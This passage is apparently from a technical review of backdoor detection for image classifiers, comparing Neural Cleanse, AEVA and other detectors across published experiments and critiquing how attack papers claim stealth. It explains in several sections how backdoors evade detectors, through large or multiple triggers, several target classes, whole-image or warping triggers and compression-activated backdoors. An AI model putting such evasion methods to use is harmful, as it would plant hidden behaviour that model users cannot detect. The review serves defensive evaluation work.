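| CIFAR-100 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.999 |

AEVA had a higher AUROC than Neural Cleanse in six of the 12 combinations of attack and data set, a lower one in five and the same in one. DL-TND had a higher AUROC than AEVA in all 12. Guo and colleagues describe AEVA's performance as comparable to that of the white-box detectors. This is fair for Neural Cleanse, but DL-TND made far fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-10 BadNets models, DL-TND misclassified about 0.8% of the models and AEVA about 8.5%. A user who has the weights therefore has little reason to choose AEVA.

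### Pictures and queries

AEVA needs more pictures than L-RED, the perceptual detector that worked with as few as two per class. On TinyImageNet, AEVA reached its best results with 32 per class. It does not need pictures from every class, which helps users who have examples of only a few. With pictures from only eight of the 200 classes, it still found the backdoor in most of the 60 BadNets models tested.

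The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle. With 40 pictures per class, scoring all ten CIFAR-10 classes takes 3,600 searches, and making just one gradient estimate per search takes 720,000 queries in total. The corresponding figures for TinyImageNet are about 1.6 million searches and 318 million queries. Someone who has the model on a device can run it as often as the hardware allows, but an online service may charge for each query or block a user who sends so many.

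### Larger triggers, more triggers and more target classes

On TinyImageNet, Guo and colleagues varied the size of the BadNets and watermark triggers, training 60 models for each size and attack. AEVA correctly classified at least 71.7% of the models when the trigger was smaller than 14 × 14 pixels. Beyond that size, it failed to identify the infected class. A 14 × 14 square covers only 4.8% of a 64 × 64 image. Neural Cleanse still worked against a square of the same size on the much smaller GTSRB images, where it covers 19%, although the two tests used different data and networks.

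Several triggers for the same class also weaken the peak, because the perturbation can be spread across them. AEVA classified 81.7% of the TinyImageNet models correctly when the triggers were two 4 × 4 squares in different places, but only 48.3% when there were three. Neural Cleanse still detected the infected class with nine triggers, because it only has to find the smallest one.

Guo and colleagues improved these results to 93.3% and 88.3% by summing the five largest values in each perturbation instead of taking only the largest. They report no loss of accuracy on clean models. The change addresses the cause of the problem, but an attacker could respond with larger or more numerous triggers. They reply that four or more triggers reduced the model's ordinary accuracy on TinyImageNet by at least 3.7%. The drop may be smaller on simpler tasks.

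The outlier test is less reliable when a model has several target classes. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues gave each target class its own 2 × 2 trigger. AEVA correctly classified at least 78.3% of the models with one or two targets but became unreliable with three, even though the median and MAD can in theory withstand four outliers among ten classes.

An attacker who knows how AEVA works could try to evade it by infecting more classes. Guo and colleagues consider this impractical on larger tasks because it reduces accuracy. When they infected more than 14 of the 200 TinyImageNet classes, accuracy fell to 57.6% or less, about three percentage points below a normal model. But some of their models with only one infected class had an accuracy of 59.0%, so the drop would hardly reveal the attack. On CIFAR-10, infecting three of the ten classes is enough to escape detection. If an attacker needed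 to infect about the same proportion on TinyImageNet, or 60 classes, the loss of accuracy would probably be larger and the argument would be stronger.

Popovic and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared AEVA with their own detector, DeBackdoor. AEVA was effective against an attack that plants different backdoors in several models, because each backdoor used a small patch and a single target class. They explain that AEVA has difficulty with All2All attacks because many classes are infected and none has to be an outlier.

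### Whether the missed attacks are conspicuous or fragile

Guo and colleagues argue that attacks with large triggers are impractical because either people can see the trigger, or it is so faint that the network becomes sensitive to small disturbances.

A trigger's visibility is a poor guide to whether AEVA will catch the attack. The standard trigger in AEVA's own tests is an opaque 4 × 4 square in a 32 × 32 picture, which is easy to see, so these backdoors would also be impractical if a person inspected every picture.

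Some triggers that change the whole picture are also much less visible than a small square. *SATBA* describes an attack that hides a different pattern in each picture. On CIFAR-10, the average squared difference between the clean and triggered pictures was 22.9, or a change of about 5 of the 255 brightness levels. For a BadNets patch, the average squared difference was 89.1. The backdoored network had an AEVA index well below 4 and classified 90.4% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 91.1% for a clean network. These figures come from the attack's developers, and a small numerical difference doesn't prove that people would overlook the trigger. Still, the results don't support the claim that a trigger has to be conspicuous to escape AEVA.

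To test the claim about fragility, Guo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with faint watermarks of different sizes, each blended in at a weight of 0.1. They then added random noise to normal pictures, up to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 6 brightness levels), and counted how many the network misclassified.

| Watermark | Normal pictures misclassified after adding noise |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 67.8% |
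| 16 × 16 pixels | 6.42% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 1.41% |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 0.24% |
| None | 0.2% |

The result for the whole-picture watermark is surprising, because random noise should seldom push a picture toward one particular trigger. It also suggests a simple extra test, in which users with hard-label access add faint noise to their clean pictures and check whether many move to the same class.

The other rows weaken the argument. A 16 × 16 watermark covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture and has more pixels than the largest triggers AEVA could detect on TinyImageNet. With this watermark, the network still classified more than 93% of the noisy pictures correctly. If AEVA's size limit is similar on CIFAR-10, such a trigger could escape detection without making the network obviously fragile.

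The experiment also does not show whether every whole-picture trigger has this weakness. Guo and colleagues chose the watermarks at random. If these were patterns of random pixels, the network may have learned to treat any noise as the trigger. A smoother pattern might avoid this problem. The imperceptible pattern by Zhong and colleagues, at least, barely reduced ordinary accuracy.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, provide some independent support for the idea that backdoors change how a network treats clean pictures. They mapped the predicted classes on planes through three clean pictures. In backdoored models, including those attacked with several kinds of invisible trigger, the areas belonging to these pictures were smaller and the target class often surrounded them. However, the maps extend far beyond the three pictures, into mixtures that no camera would produce. The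 maps show that a backdoor can leave traces in a network's labels, but not that small disturbances would cause frequent errors in normal use.

Triggers that warp the picture are a clearer problem for AEVA. Popovic and colleagues found that it performed close to guessing on WaNet, an attack that bends each picture slightly. It did better on LIRA, which generates a faint noise pattern for each picture. They attribute the better result to fixed triggers that the network learns as a by-product and that AEVA can find. WaNet is a practical attack by the usual measures. In *SATBA*'s tests on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, it succeeded 99.9% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean pictures by less than one percentage point.

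Guo and colleagues did not test feature-space triggers, which change a picture's style instead of adding a pattern to it. They consider these triggers out of scope, arguing that a change of style is easy to see and hard to achieve in front of a surveillance camera, since the attacker would have to alter the background too. This argument is reasonable for a fixed camera, but it does not apply to a service that accepts uploaded photographs, where an attacker can edit the whole picture and an unusual colour filter would not look out of place.

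## Independent tests: reproductions, clean-model audits and reviews

A detector's developers choose the networks, attacks and settings for their tests, and good results may depend on those choices. Other researchers have since tested Neural Cleanse on deeper networks, newer attacks, public models and compressed models.

### Deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues ran the published code of Neural Cleanse on backdoors that it should have been able to detect. Each backdoor had one target class, worked on pictures of every class and was triggered by a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the picture. They did nothing to hide the backdoors from the detector. Varying only the task and the network made Neural Cleanse fail in two ways.

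One failure is the two-class case, in which the anomaly index is always 0.67 and can never reach the threshold.

Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, for 16 models in all. Every backdoor succeeded more than 99.3% of the time, and none reduced accuracy on clean pictures by more than 0.6 percentage points. The table shows which models had an index above 2.

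| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | Backdoored model only | Both models |
| ResNet101 | 101 | Neither model | Both models |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | Neither model | Neither model |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | Neither model | Neither model |

Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones. It distinguished the backdoored version from the clean one only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. The gap between their anomaly indices tended to shrink as the networks became deeper. The number of weights does not explain this, since ResNeXt152 is deeper than VGG19 but has fewer weights (33 million against 39 million). But the four networks differ in more than depth, and with one model of each kind the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

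The two false alarms are not surprising, because under a normal distribution 63% of clean models with 43 classes would be flagged. The five misses are more serious. In each of those models, a trigger of about 36 pixels sends nearly every picture to the target class, so a mask of that size must exist. Either the search did not find it, or the clean classes had masks of a similar size. The search probably failed, because in the deeper networks the recovered triggers looked more like objects of the target class than like the white patch. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct.

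Qiu and colleagues still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they tested. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find one that drives pictures towards a single class. With 11% of the training pictures poisoned, it missed backdoors that succeeded over 99% of the time. MNTD trains a classifier on thousands of clean and backdoored models. When Qiu and colleagues set its threshold using those training models, it classified new models correctly about half the time, no better than guessing.

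### Eight attacks under the same conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each group trains its own models. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, a platform that runs many attacks and defences under shared settings. They trained ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks and calculated the average anomaly index of the target class. The trigger was an opaque 3 × 3 patch with a mask norm of 9.

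The table gives their results for Neural Cleanse. The overlap is the number of pixels in both the real and the recovered mask, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Attack | Average index (± standard deviation) | Norm of recovered mask | Overlap with real mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 ± 0.65 | 4.98 | 0.55 |
| Trojan Attack | 2.69 ± 0.47 | 4.65 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 2.67 ± 0.51 | 5.84 | 0.42 |
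| Reflection Backdoor | 2.48 ± 0.51 | 2.64 | 0.89 |
| Targeted Backdoor (varying position) | 2.44 ± 0.38 | 3.53 | not defined |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 ± 0.20 | 7.52 | 0.21 |
| Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 8.63 | 0.13 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor (ESB) | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 35.16 | 0.00 |

The average index is above 2 for six of the eight attacks, but many individual models could still be missed. If the indices are roughly normally distributed, about 27% of the Latent Backdoor models and 5% of the BadNets models would fall below 2. The comparison also has no column for clean models. Since roughly a fifth of clean ten-class models should exceed 2 by chance, an index of 2.12 is weak evidence of a backdoor.

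ESB and IMC escape detection for different reasons. ESB leaves the original network unchanged and adds a separate module that overrides the network's output when it detects the trigger. The module needs an almost exact match, so the search gets little or no signal from a partly correct trigger. The real trigger is tiny, as Neural Cleanse assumes, but the search recovers a mask nearly four times as large. A user who knows what the network should look like could notice the extra module. Pang and colleagues found that averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each image stopped ESB almost completely.

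IMC adjusts the trigger and the network together, so that the network has to change as little as possible. The search finds a small mask, about as large as the real one but mostly on different pixels. A mask of fewer than nine pixels in a picture of 1,024 can avoid being flagged only if the clean classes also have small masks or their mask sizes differ widely. The comparison between classes therefore fails, even though the search has found a working trigger.

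TABOR, a version of Neural Cleanse with additional penalties on the trigger, produced a similar pattern, with average indices of 1.89 for IMC and 0.89 for ESB. ABS did better, with an average index above 2 for all seven attacks to which it applied. Qiu and colleagues, however, found failures when they ran ABS on models with 11% poisoning. The two groups trained their models differently, and the ranking of detectors seems to depend on such details.

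### Public models that should be clean

The original Neural Cleanse experiments included only five clean models, too few to measure a false-alarm rate. For *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 image classifiers that other people had published online in software libraries, on competition sites and alongside research papers. They ran Neural Cleanse on the models for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with one class per digit. They excluded models made for security research, assumed that the rest had no backdoors, and counted every alarm as false.

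Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models. The CIFAR-10 rate is close to the 21% expected for ten classes under a normal distribution, but this is partly luck, since SVHN also has ten classes and its rate is lower.

Zhang and colleagues write that these rates are much higher than those in the original experiments, but those experiments included too few clean models to rule out a rate this high.

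This audit's strength is the variety of its models. Many people trained them for their own purposes, often tuning them carefully for high accuracy, so they resemble what a buyer might download more closely than models that one research group trains for an experiment. But an audit of clean models cannot measure how many backdoors a detector finds, and a program that accepts every model would get a perfect score.

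The two other methods in the audit, STRIP and NEO, raised no false alarms, possibly in part because they rarely raise any alarm. Both look for triggers in individual pictures instead of inspecting the model. When Pang and colleagues allowed them to flag 5% of clean pictures wrongly, STRIP detected 7% of the pictures with a BadNets trigger and NEO detected 29%.

The audit also depends on the public models being clean. Nobody can prove this for every model, but a few hidden backdoors would barely change the result. If 1% of the CIFAR-10 models had a backdoor and Neural Cleanse found all of them, the false-alarm rate among the others would be 20.1% instead of 20.9%.

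Zhang and colleagues tried to confirm the assumption by inspecting the recovered triggers. One mask for an SVHN model showed the digit 8, and one for a CIFAR-10 model showed the outline of a bird, the class that Neural Cleanse had flagged. The masks covered most of the object, so the search had practically reproduced the picture. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the alarms were false and that users could easily dismiss such cases by eye.

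That advice is risky because the triggers recovered from the deep backdoored networks of Qiu and colleagues also resembled objects of the target class. A bird-shaped mask may mean that the model is clean or that the search missed a backdoor. The origin of the public models is better evidence that they are clean than the appearance of the masks.

Neural Cleanse took about 13 minutes for a small CIFAR-10 network, at least 25 times as long as STRIP or NEO. Zhang and colleagues expect it to take at least 100 times longer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about 22 hours per model. They therefore limited the audit to data sets with ten classes, so it provides no false-alarm rate for larger tasks, where the fixed threshold should cause more problems.

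### A target class that does not stand out

Most tests of Neural Cleanse use dirty-label attacks. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) included Narcissus, a clean-label attack that covers correctly labelled pictures of the target class with a faint pattern. They searched for a trigger for every class, as Neural Cleanse does, and ranked the classes by recovered mask size, smallest first.

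The target class had the sixth-smallest mask of ten in one CIFAR-10 network and the ninth-smallest in another, so no threshold for unusually small masks could have identified it. Every class had a compact trigger of roughly 30 to 50 pixels that worked about 96% of the time.

The bound behind Neural Cleanse does not rule this out, because a faint pattern over the whole picture can have a much larger mask norm than the 30 to 50 pixels needed for each class here.

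Arazzi and Nocera also tried a score from their own detector, which trains an adapter (a small set of additional weights) towards each class while keeping the original network fixed. The score measures how closely the adapter's change aligns with the network's existing weights. In dirty-label attacks, the target class tends to have an unusually high score because the network already contains a shortcut to it. The Narcissus target had an unusually low score, so a ranking from high to low put it last.

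Flagging extreme scores on either side, regardless of sign, put the Narcissus target among the top three classes, though never first. But the share of BadNets targets that ranked first fell to 29%, from 86% under the detector's usual rule, and clean models began to look more suspicious than backdoored ones. One clean model had a class 2.08 units from the median, while the real Narcissus targets were 0.8 to 1.4 units away.

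The low score was not a stable sign of the attack either. When Arazzi and Nocera calculated it with three different methods of generating artificial pictures, one network's target class scored -1.02, 0.74 and -0.57. They concluded that its position on the low side was noise, so their result does not support looking for clean-label backdoors on the low tail. It still illustrates a weakness of signed thresholds, which depend on knowing in advance which direction is suspicious.

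No detector in the comparison found the Narcissus target reliably. Arazzi and Nocera ran Neural Cleanse on two networks, and it did not rank the target first in either. Their own detector ranked it first in one of four. These samples are very small, but the unreliable detectors use several kinds of score.

Neural Cleanse also did poorly in Arazzi and Nocera's larger test on dirty-label attacks, ranking the true target first in 35.1% of the models, compared with 79.6% to 86.7% for three other detectors. A ranking needs no threshold, so a badly chosen cut-off cannot explain the result. The attacks included WaNet, whose warped images do not fit the trigger equation. Arazzi and Nocera were also promoting a rival detector. Its confidence check, which determines whether to act on a suspected class, wrongly allowed action on 10 of 24 clean models with ten classes.

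### Compressed models

Companies often compress a network before putting it on a phone or a server. Quantisation does this by storing the weights as low-bit integers, such as 8-bit integers (INT8), instead of 32-bit decimals. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether detectors still work on the compressed model.

They trained one backdoored network on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, using a white 3 × 3 square as the trigger, and applied five defences to each at three levels of precision. The defences detected a backdoor in two of ten tests at full precision and in none after conversion to INT8. The backdoors' success rates were 99.8% and 99.4% both before and after the conversion.

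All five defences had a detection rate of zero after INT8 quantisation, but only Neural Cleanse had detected any backdoors at full precision, with two detections. The experiment therefore cannot show whether quantisation harmed the other four. Pandey and Ye used standard settings, which they acknowledge may not have suited their models.

With Neural Cleanse, the target class in the full-precision CIFAR-10 model had a trigger norm of 215.6, and the median was 282.1. In the INT8 model, every class had a norm of exactly 27.9. Because the norms are identical, no class can be an outlier, and the anomaly index is undefined because the MAD is zero.

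Pandey and Ye believe that rounding the weights creates flat regions and jumps in the quantity the search minimises, so the search ends at the same poor solution for every class. A simpler explanation is that the search received no gradients. According to *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), a paper on a related attack, current software does not directly support computing gradients for quantised models. Without gradients, the search cannot determine which changes make the target class more likely. Only the penalty on the trigger's size would still have an effect, and it would shrink the trigger the same way for every class.

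The results at 4-bit precision support this explanation. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights much more coarsely but then ran the network in floating-point arithmetic, which allows gradients. Neural Cleanse again detected the backdoor on GTSRB. It missed the one on CIFAR-10, but there the rounding had reduced the model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. If coarse weights alone made the search fail, the 4-bit GTSRB model should have been harder to inspect than the 8-bit one.

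Pandey and Ye recommend testing a model before compressing it, which is sensible whichever explanation is right. A user who receives only the compressed version could try converting the weights back to decimals before testing it. AEVA might also suit compressed models because it needs no gradients, though Pandey and Ye did not try it.

Even the detections at full precision were less convincing than those in the original Neural Cleanse experiments. The target's norm was only 24% below the median. The real trigger covers nine pixels, so its norm is 9, or 27 if each colour channel counts separately. The search returned a trigger at least eight times that size, which is far from the smallest solution.

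### How researchers test their defences

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading security and AI conferences. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. The five attacks they used most often all dated from 2021 or earlier.

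The review describes clean-label attacks as largely overlooked but gives no exact count. It is inconsistent about adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. The introduction states that researchers almost never test against such attackers, but the detailed analysis finds that they considered one for about 58% of the 183 defences (roughly 106). The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The 58% figure is more credible than the introduction's claim, although considering an adaptive attacker may mean anything from a brief experiment to a determined attempt to break the defence.

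Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model, so for detectors the false-alarm rate, which Zhang and colleagues found to be so high, is often missing. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time. About 80% came with code, which others can use to fill these gaps.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using the default settings from each defence's code. Most of the experiments tested methods for removing or preventing backdoors, and they showed that a method can work on a small data set but fail on a larger one. Networks treated with one removal method, neural attention distillation, had an accuracy of 62% to 68% on CIFAR-100 but only 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, the level of random guessing.

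They tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors, Unicorn and BAN, separately on ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets backdoors and those of AdvDoor, an attack that uses one adversarial pattern for all pictures, but missed those of Narcissus. This was a failure only on CIFAR-100, where the Narcissus backdoor succeeded between 47% and 84% of the time, depending on the network. On MNIST, the backdoor hardly worked.

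This agrees with the clean-label result of Arazzi and Nocera, but both also worked on the review, so the two findings are not fully independent. The experiment with ten poisoned models measured detections but not false alarms, the reverse of the audit of public models, so a detector that flagged every model would have scored perfectly.

None of these six studies tested AEVA or the two perceptual detectors. The outside evidence on AEVA comes from researchers with a stake in the outcome: Popovic and colleagues, who have a rival detector, and the developers of the attack in *SATBA*. The large number of queries AEVA needs may discourage others from testing it. Its accuracy on the 1,440 models that Guo and colleagues trained therefore still lacks the kind of outside check that exposed Neural Cleanse's false alarms.

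## Low anomaly scores as evidence that an attack is stealthy

Many published anomaly indices come from people who design attacks. They train a model with their new backdoor, run Neural Cleanse on it and report the index. If the index is below 2, they call the attack undetected. For example, *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its index is "still less than 2, which means the attack still stays stealthy".

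"Stealthy" can also mean that people do not notice the trigger. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) claim both kinds of stealth in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, an early example of the convention. They use two measures of visual similarity to show that triggered pictures look like the originals, and they argue that their attacks "effectively thwart" Neural Cleanse and its variant TABOR. The two claims need separate evidence, because a detector can find triggers that people miss. The chess-board triggers of Xiang and colleagues were too faint to notice, but the faint-trigger detector found nearly all of them.

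### Indices from attack papers

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label attack with a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of an attack that hides faint patterns in the red, green and blue channels. One version has a single target class and needs the patterns in all three channels, while the other gives each channel its own target class. The attack by Nguyen and colleagues adds a faint wave pattern.

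The table also includes Ma, Qiu and colleagues' horizontal class backdoor, whose trigger works only on pictures that share some ordinary feature, such as a facial expression.

| Model | Neural Cleanse index | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | Small patch |
| Checkerboard, 100 ImageNet classes | 1.12 | Small patch |
| Multi-channel, one target, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | Small patch |
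| Multi-channel, one target, TinyImageNet | 1.52 | Small patch |
| Multi-channel, three targets, CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | Small patch, one target class |
| Multi-channel, three targets, TinyImageNet | Flagged | Small patch, one target class |
| Clean model of Xue and colleagues | 1.32 | None |
| Wave pattern, CIFAR-10 | Below 2 | Small patch |
| Horizontal class backdoor | 1.55 to 1.72 (averages) | Works on all source pictures |

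Most of these indices would be unremarkable in a clean model. If the scores are normally distributed, the smallest of ten masks has an index above 1.5 in about half of all clean models, so 1.52 and 1.65 are ordinary values, as is the clean model's 1.32. An index of 0.81 or less would occur in about one clean model in ten.

The index of 1.12 is harder to interpret. With 100 classes, the smallest mask in a clean model should typically have an index of about 2.5, and a value as low as 1.12 should occur in fewer than one model in a million. The mask sizes may have had a distribution with a short lower tail, like those of the clean YouTube Face model. Or 1.12 may be the index of the target class rather than of the smallest mask. Running Neural Cleanse on a clean model with the same settings would help settle this, but Yang and colleagues give no such result.

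Xue and colleagues call their attack robust even though Neural Cleanse flagged one of the four backdoored models. That model's true target classes were 0, 1 and 2, and Neural Cleanse flagged 0, 2 and 7. They argue that the recovered triggers looked nothing like the real ones and that an attacker could still use class 1. But the result would still have given a buyer good reason to reject the model. In the original Neural Cleanse experiments, the triggers recovered from the two Trojan models also looked different from the real ones, and those cases are still counted as successful detections.

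### Why a strong whole-image trigger passes

Yang and colleagues explain their low indices by noting that Neural Cleanse favours small masks, whereas their trigger covers every pixel. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changes each pixel by up to 10 of the 255 brightness levels. Under the trigger equation, moving a mid-grey pixel that far towards black or white requires a mask value of about 0.08, which gives a mask norm of about 80 over 1,024 pixels.

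In the CIFAR-10 networks that Arazzi and Nocera tested, every class had a compact trigger of roughly 30 to 50 pixels, so a norm of 80 is not unusually small. If the clean classes in the Checkerboard model were similar, its real trigger would be larger than most of their masks. The same calculation gives a norm of about 6,300 for the ImageNet pictures, which have 224 × 224 pixels and a stronger trigger.

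The bound behind Neural Cleanse also requires a trigger that works on nearly every picture. The search targets a 99% success rate, but the Checkerboard trigger succeeded on only 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 83.8% of the ImageNet ones. It reached 99.8% on CIFAR-10 only at one and a half times its normal strength (a norm of about 120). The wave pattern of Nguyen and colleagues succeeded about 81% of the time. A backdoor that often fails gives the search less of a shortcut, so these attacks may seem stealthy partly because they are weaker.

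Neural Cleanse can detect a trigger that covers the whole image. The faint chess-board pattern of Xiang and colleagues corresponds to a mask norm of about 5, less than that of many opaque patches. Neural Cleanse detected this pattern in every network where the trigger worked on nine source classes, though it also falsely flagged some clean networks.

A low Neural Cleanse index is therefore weak evidence that an attack would evade detectors that search for other kinds of change. The faint-trigger detector searches for a change added to the picture, which suits these patterns much better. Whether it would catch Checkerboard is unclear. The trigger's L2 norm is about 2.2 on CIFAR-10, larger than the average change of 1.24 between clean pairs in Xiang and colleagues' networks. But their detector also caught strong chess-board triggers, because much fainter copies activated the same backdoor.

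Yang and colleagues tested 19 general defences, including MM-BD, a margin-based method that does not assume a small trigger. On CIFAR-10, the target class had a margin of 5.03, within the range of the other classes (4.73 to 5.96). This is better evidence of stealth than the Neural Cleanse index of 0.96, because the attack does not obviously violate MM-BD's assumptions.

### What a sound test needs

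A low anomaly index is evidence that an attack is stealthy only if the same setup detects a simple backdoor. Qiu and colleagues' ordinary patches escaped detection in some deep networks. A new attack tested on one of those networks would probably get a low index too, and the researcher might attribute it to the attack's stealth when the search had failed. To check for this, the researcher can train a BadNets model with the same network and data and test whether the detector flags it. Xue and colleagues tested a clean model but no such patch backdoor.

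Clean models are necessary because the usual range of the index varies with the data set, the network and the search settings. They should have the same training procedure as the backdoored ones, apart from the backdoor. Otherwise, a difference in the index may come from some other part of the training.

A low anomaly index on one model is not enough to show that an attack is stealthy, because the index varies between models with the same backdoor, as it did in the experiments of Pang and colleagues. Even if the detector misses every model tested, a researcher needs at least five models to show with 95% confidence that it catches fewer than half of the models with that backdoor, and at least 29 to show that it catches fewer than 10%.

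Some models can be detected even when the average anomaly index is low. Yang and colleagues generally report means over five runs. If the 0.96 is such a mean, up to two of the five models could have had an index above 2. Their test of BARBIE, a newer detector, is more informative. They ran it on 200 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and on average it flagged 7.3% of the clean models but only 2% of the backdoored ones.

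The detection rate at a fixed threshold also depends both on whether the detector ranks backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones and on whether the threshold is in the right place. Suppose all clean models have an anomaly index near 0.5 and all backdoored ones have an index near 1.5. None exceeds the threshold of 2, so the attack looks undetectable, but the AUROC is 1 and a lower threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. The result at the fixed threshold still matters, because a buyer with one model has to choose a threshold without seeing the other models.

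Researchers also need to publish their settings, because "Neural Cleanse" can refer to quite different searches. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that stays dormant in a pretrained network until the user trains the network further on clean pictures. They wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse for the test, and it differs from the published code in several ways.

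| | Published code | Version by Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on mask size (λ) | Rises and falls during the search | Fixed at 0.02 |
| Penalty for uneven masks | Not in the original formula | Yes, with weight 0.001 |
| Condition for stopping | Trigger works and mask has almost stopped shrinking | Average confidence reaches 99%, or 300 steps |
| Score for each class | Sum of the mask's values | Average of the mask's values |

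Averaging instead of summing doesn't change the anomaly index, because it divides every score by the same number. The other changes can affect the index. Jin and colleagues' search may stop as soon as the trigger works, so the mask it records may be much larger than necessary. The original search continues past that point, increasing λ to shrink the mask.

The effect of the fixed weight depends on how the program measures the mask. If it adds up the mask's values, as the published formula indicates, removing 190 pixels lowers the penalty by 3.8. The cross-entropy rises by the same amount when a perfect trigger is weakened until the network is only guessing among the test's 45 classes. Since 190 pixels are only 0.4% of a 224 × 224 picture, the search might abandon larger triggers. If the program averages the values instead, a mask over the whole picture adds only 0.02, so the penalty does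 little to shrink the mask.

Jin and colleagues' version flagged none of ten clean models and one of five models with an active backdoor. For that one, the true target was not among the five most suspicious classes. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as high as 66% and the false-alarm rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 45 classes, a threshold of 2 should flag about 64% of clean models if the scores are normally distributed, so the lack of false alarms is surprising. Their cut-off, which they do not state, may have been stricter, or their search may rarely produce outliers. Without a simple backdoor for comparison, the four misses could be due to either the attack or the detector.

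They also tested five models in which the backdoor was still dormant, and Neural Cleanse flagged none. The trigger succeeded only 0.01% of the time in those models, so there was hardly any backdoor to find. CLIP-Inspector, a detector for CLIP models (which learn from pictures paired with text), flagged all five attacked CLIP models tested. Jin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for it, but a repair based on the trigger it recovered reduced the attack's success rate to 2.2%, which suggests that it had found a real backdoor. They ran Neural Cleanse on a different type of network, so the two detection rates are not directly comparable.

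Finally, a sound test lets both sides adapt. Someone designing an attack today can study Neural Cleanse, but usually tests against a search that its developers wrote years before the attack existed. Defence papers sometimes consider an attacker who knows the defence, as Guo and colleagues did for AEVA and as more than half of the papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues did. Attack papers also need to consider a defender who knows the attack.

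Yang and colleagues include such defenders, although these clean incoming pictures instead of inspecting the model. One method subtracts the known trigger from each picture, which cut the attack's success rate to about 50% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker doubled the trigger's strength, the rate rose to 89%. Strong blurring reduced the rate almost to zero, but a modified attack raised it again to between 51% and 71%. These results show much more about how the attack would fare against a prepared defender than a single anomaly index does. An equivalent test for Neural Cleanse would replace its mask with a faint change added to the whole picture and repeat the comparison between classes.

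### A worked case: backdoors that compression activates

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) meets several of these requirements. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a large model whose backdoor becomes active only after someone compresses the model. A model repository tests the full-size version and finds nothing wrong. A developer then compresses the model for use on a phone, by quantisation or by pruning (removing less important parts of the network), and does not test it for backdoors again.

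Tian and colleagues first tested Neural Cleanse on clean models. They ran the search three times for every class and kept the smallest trigger, to reduce the risk of a poor result. With the usual threshold of 2, it still flagged six of ten clean GTSRB models built on MobileNet, a small network for phones, which is close to the 63% expected if the scores of the 43 classes were normally distributed. An index above that threshold would have been almost useless for telling whether a model had a backdoor.

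They therefore compared the highest index in each backdoored model with the highest index in each clean model and reported the AUROC. They also trained ordinary backdoored models to confirm that the detector worked in their setup. The next table gives the results for these models and for the full-size models with a compression backdoor. The attack had six versions, covering two ways of training the model and three assumptions about how the developer would compress it.

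| Data set and network | Ordinary backdoor | Compression backdoor | Compression backdoor, true target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.16 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.98 | 0.58 to 0.74 | 0 to 0.18 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.40 |
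| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.84 | 0 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.04 |

Neural Cleanse detected ordinary backdoors well in all six cases, so a broken setup cannot explain its low figures for the compression backdoors. For those, its AUROC averaged 0.50 over the 36 combinations of data set, network and attack, which is the same as guessing. With a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms, it detected 60% to 100% of the ordinary backdoors, but none of the compression backdoors in nine of the 36 combinations. Each detection rate comes from very few models, so the individual figures are rough.

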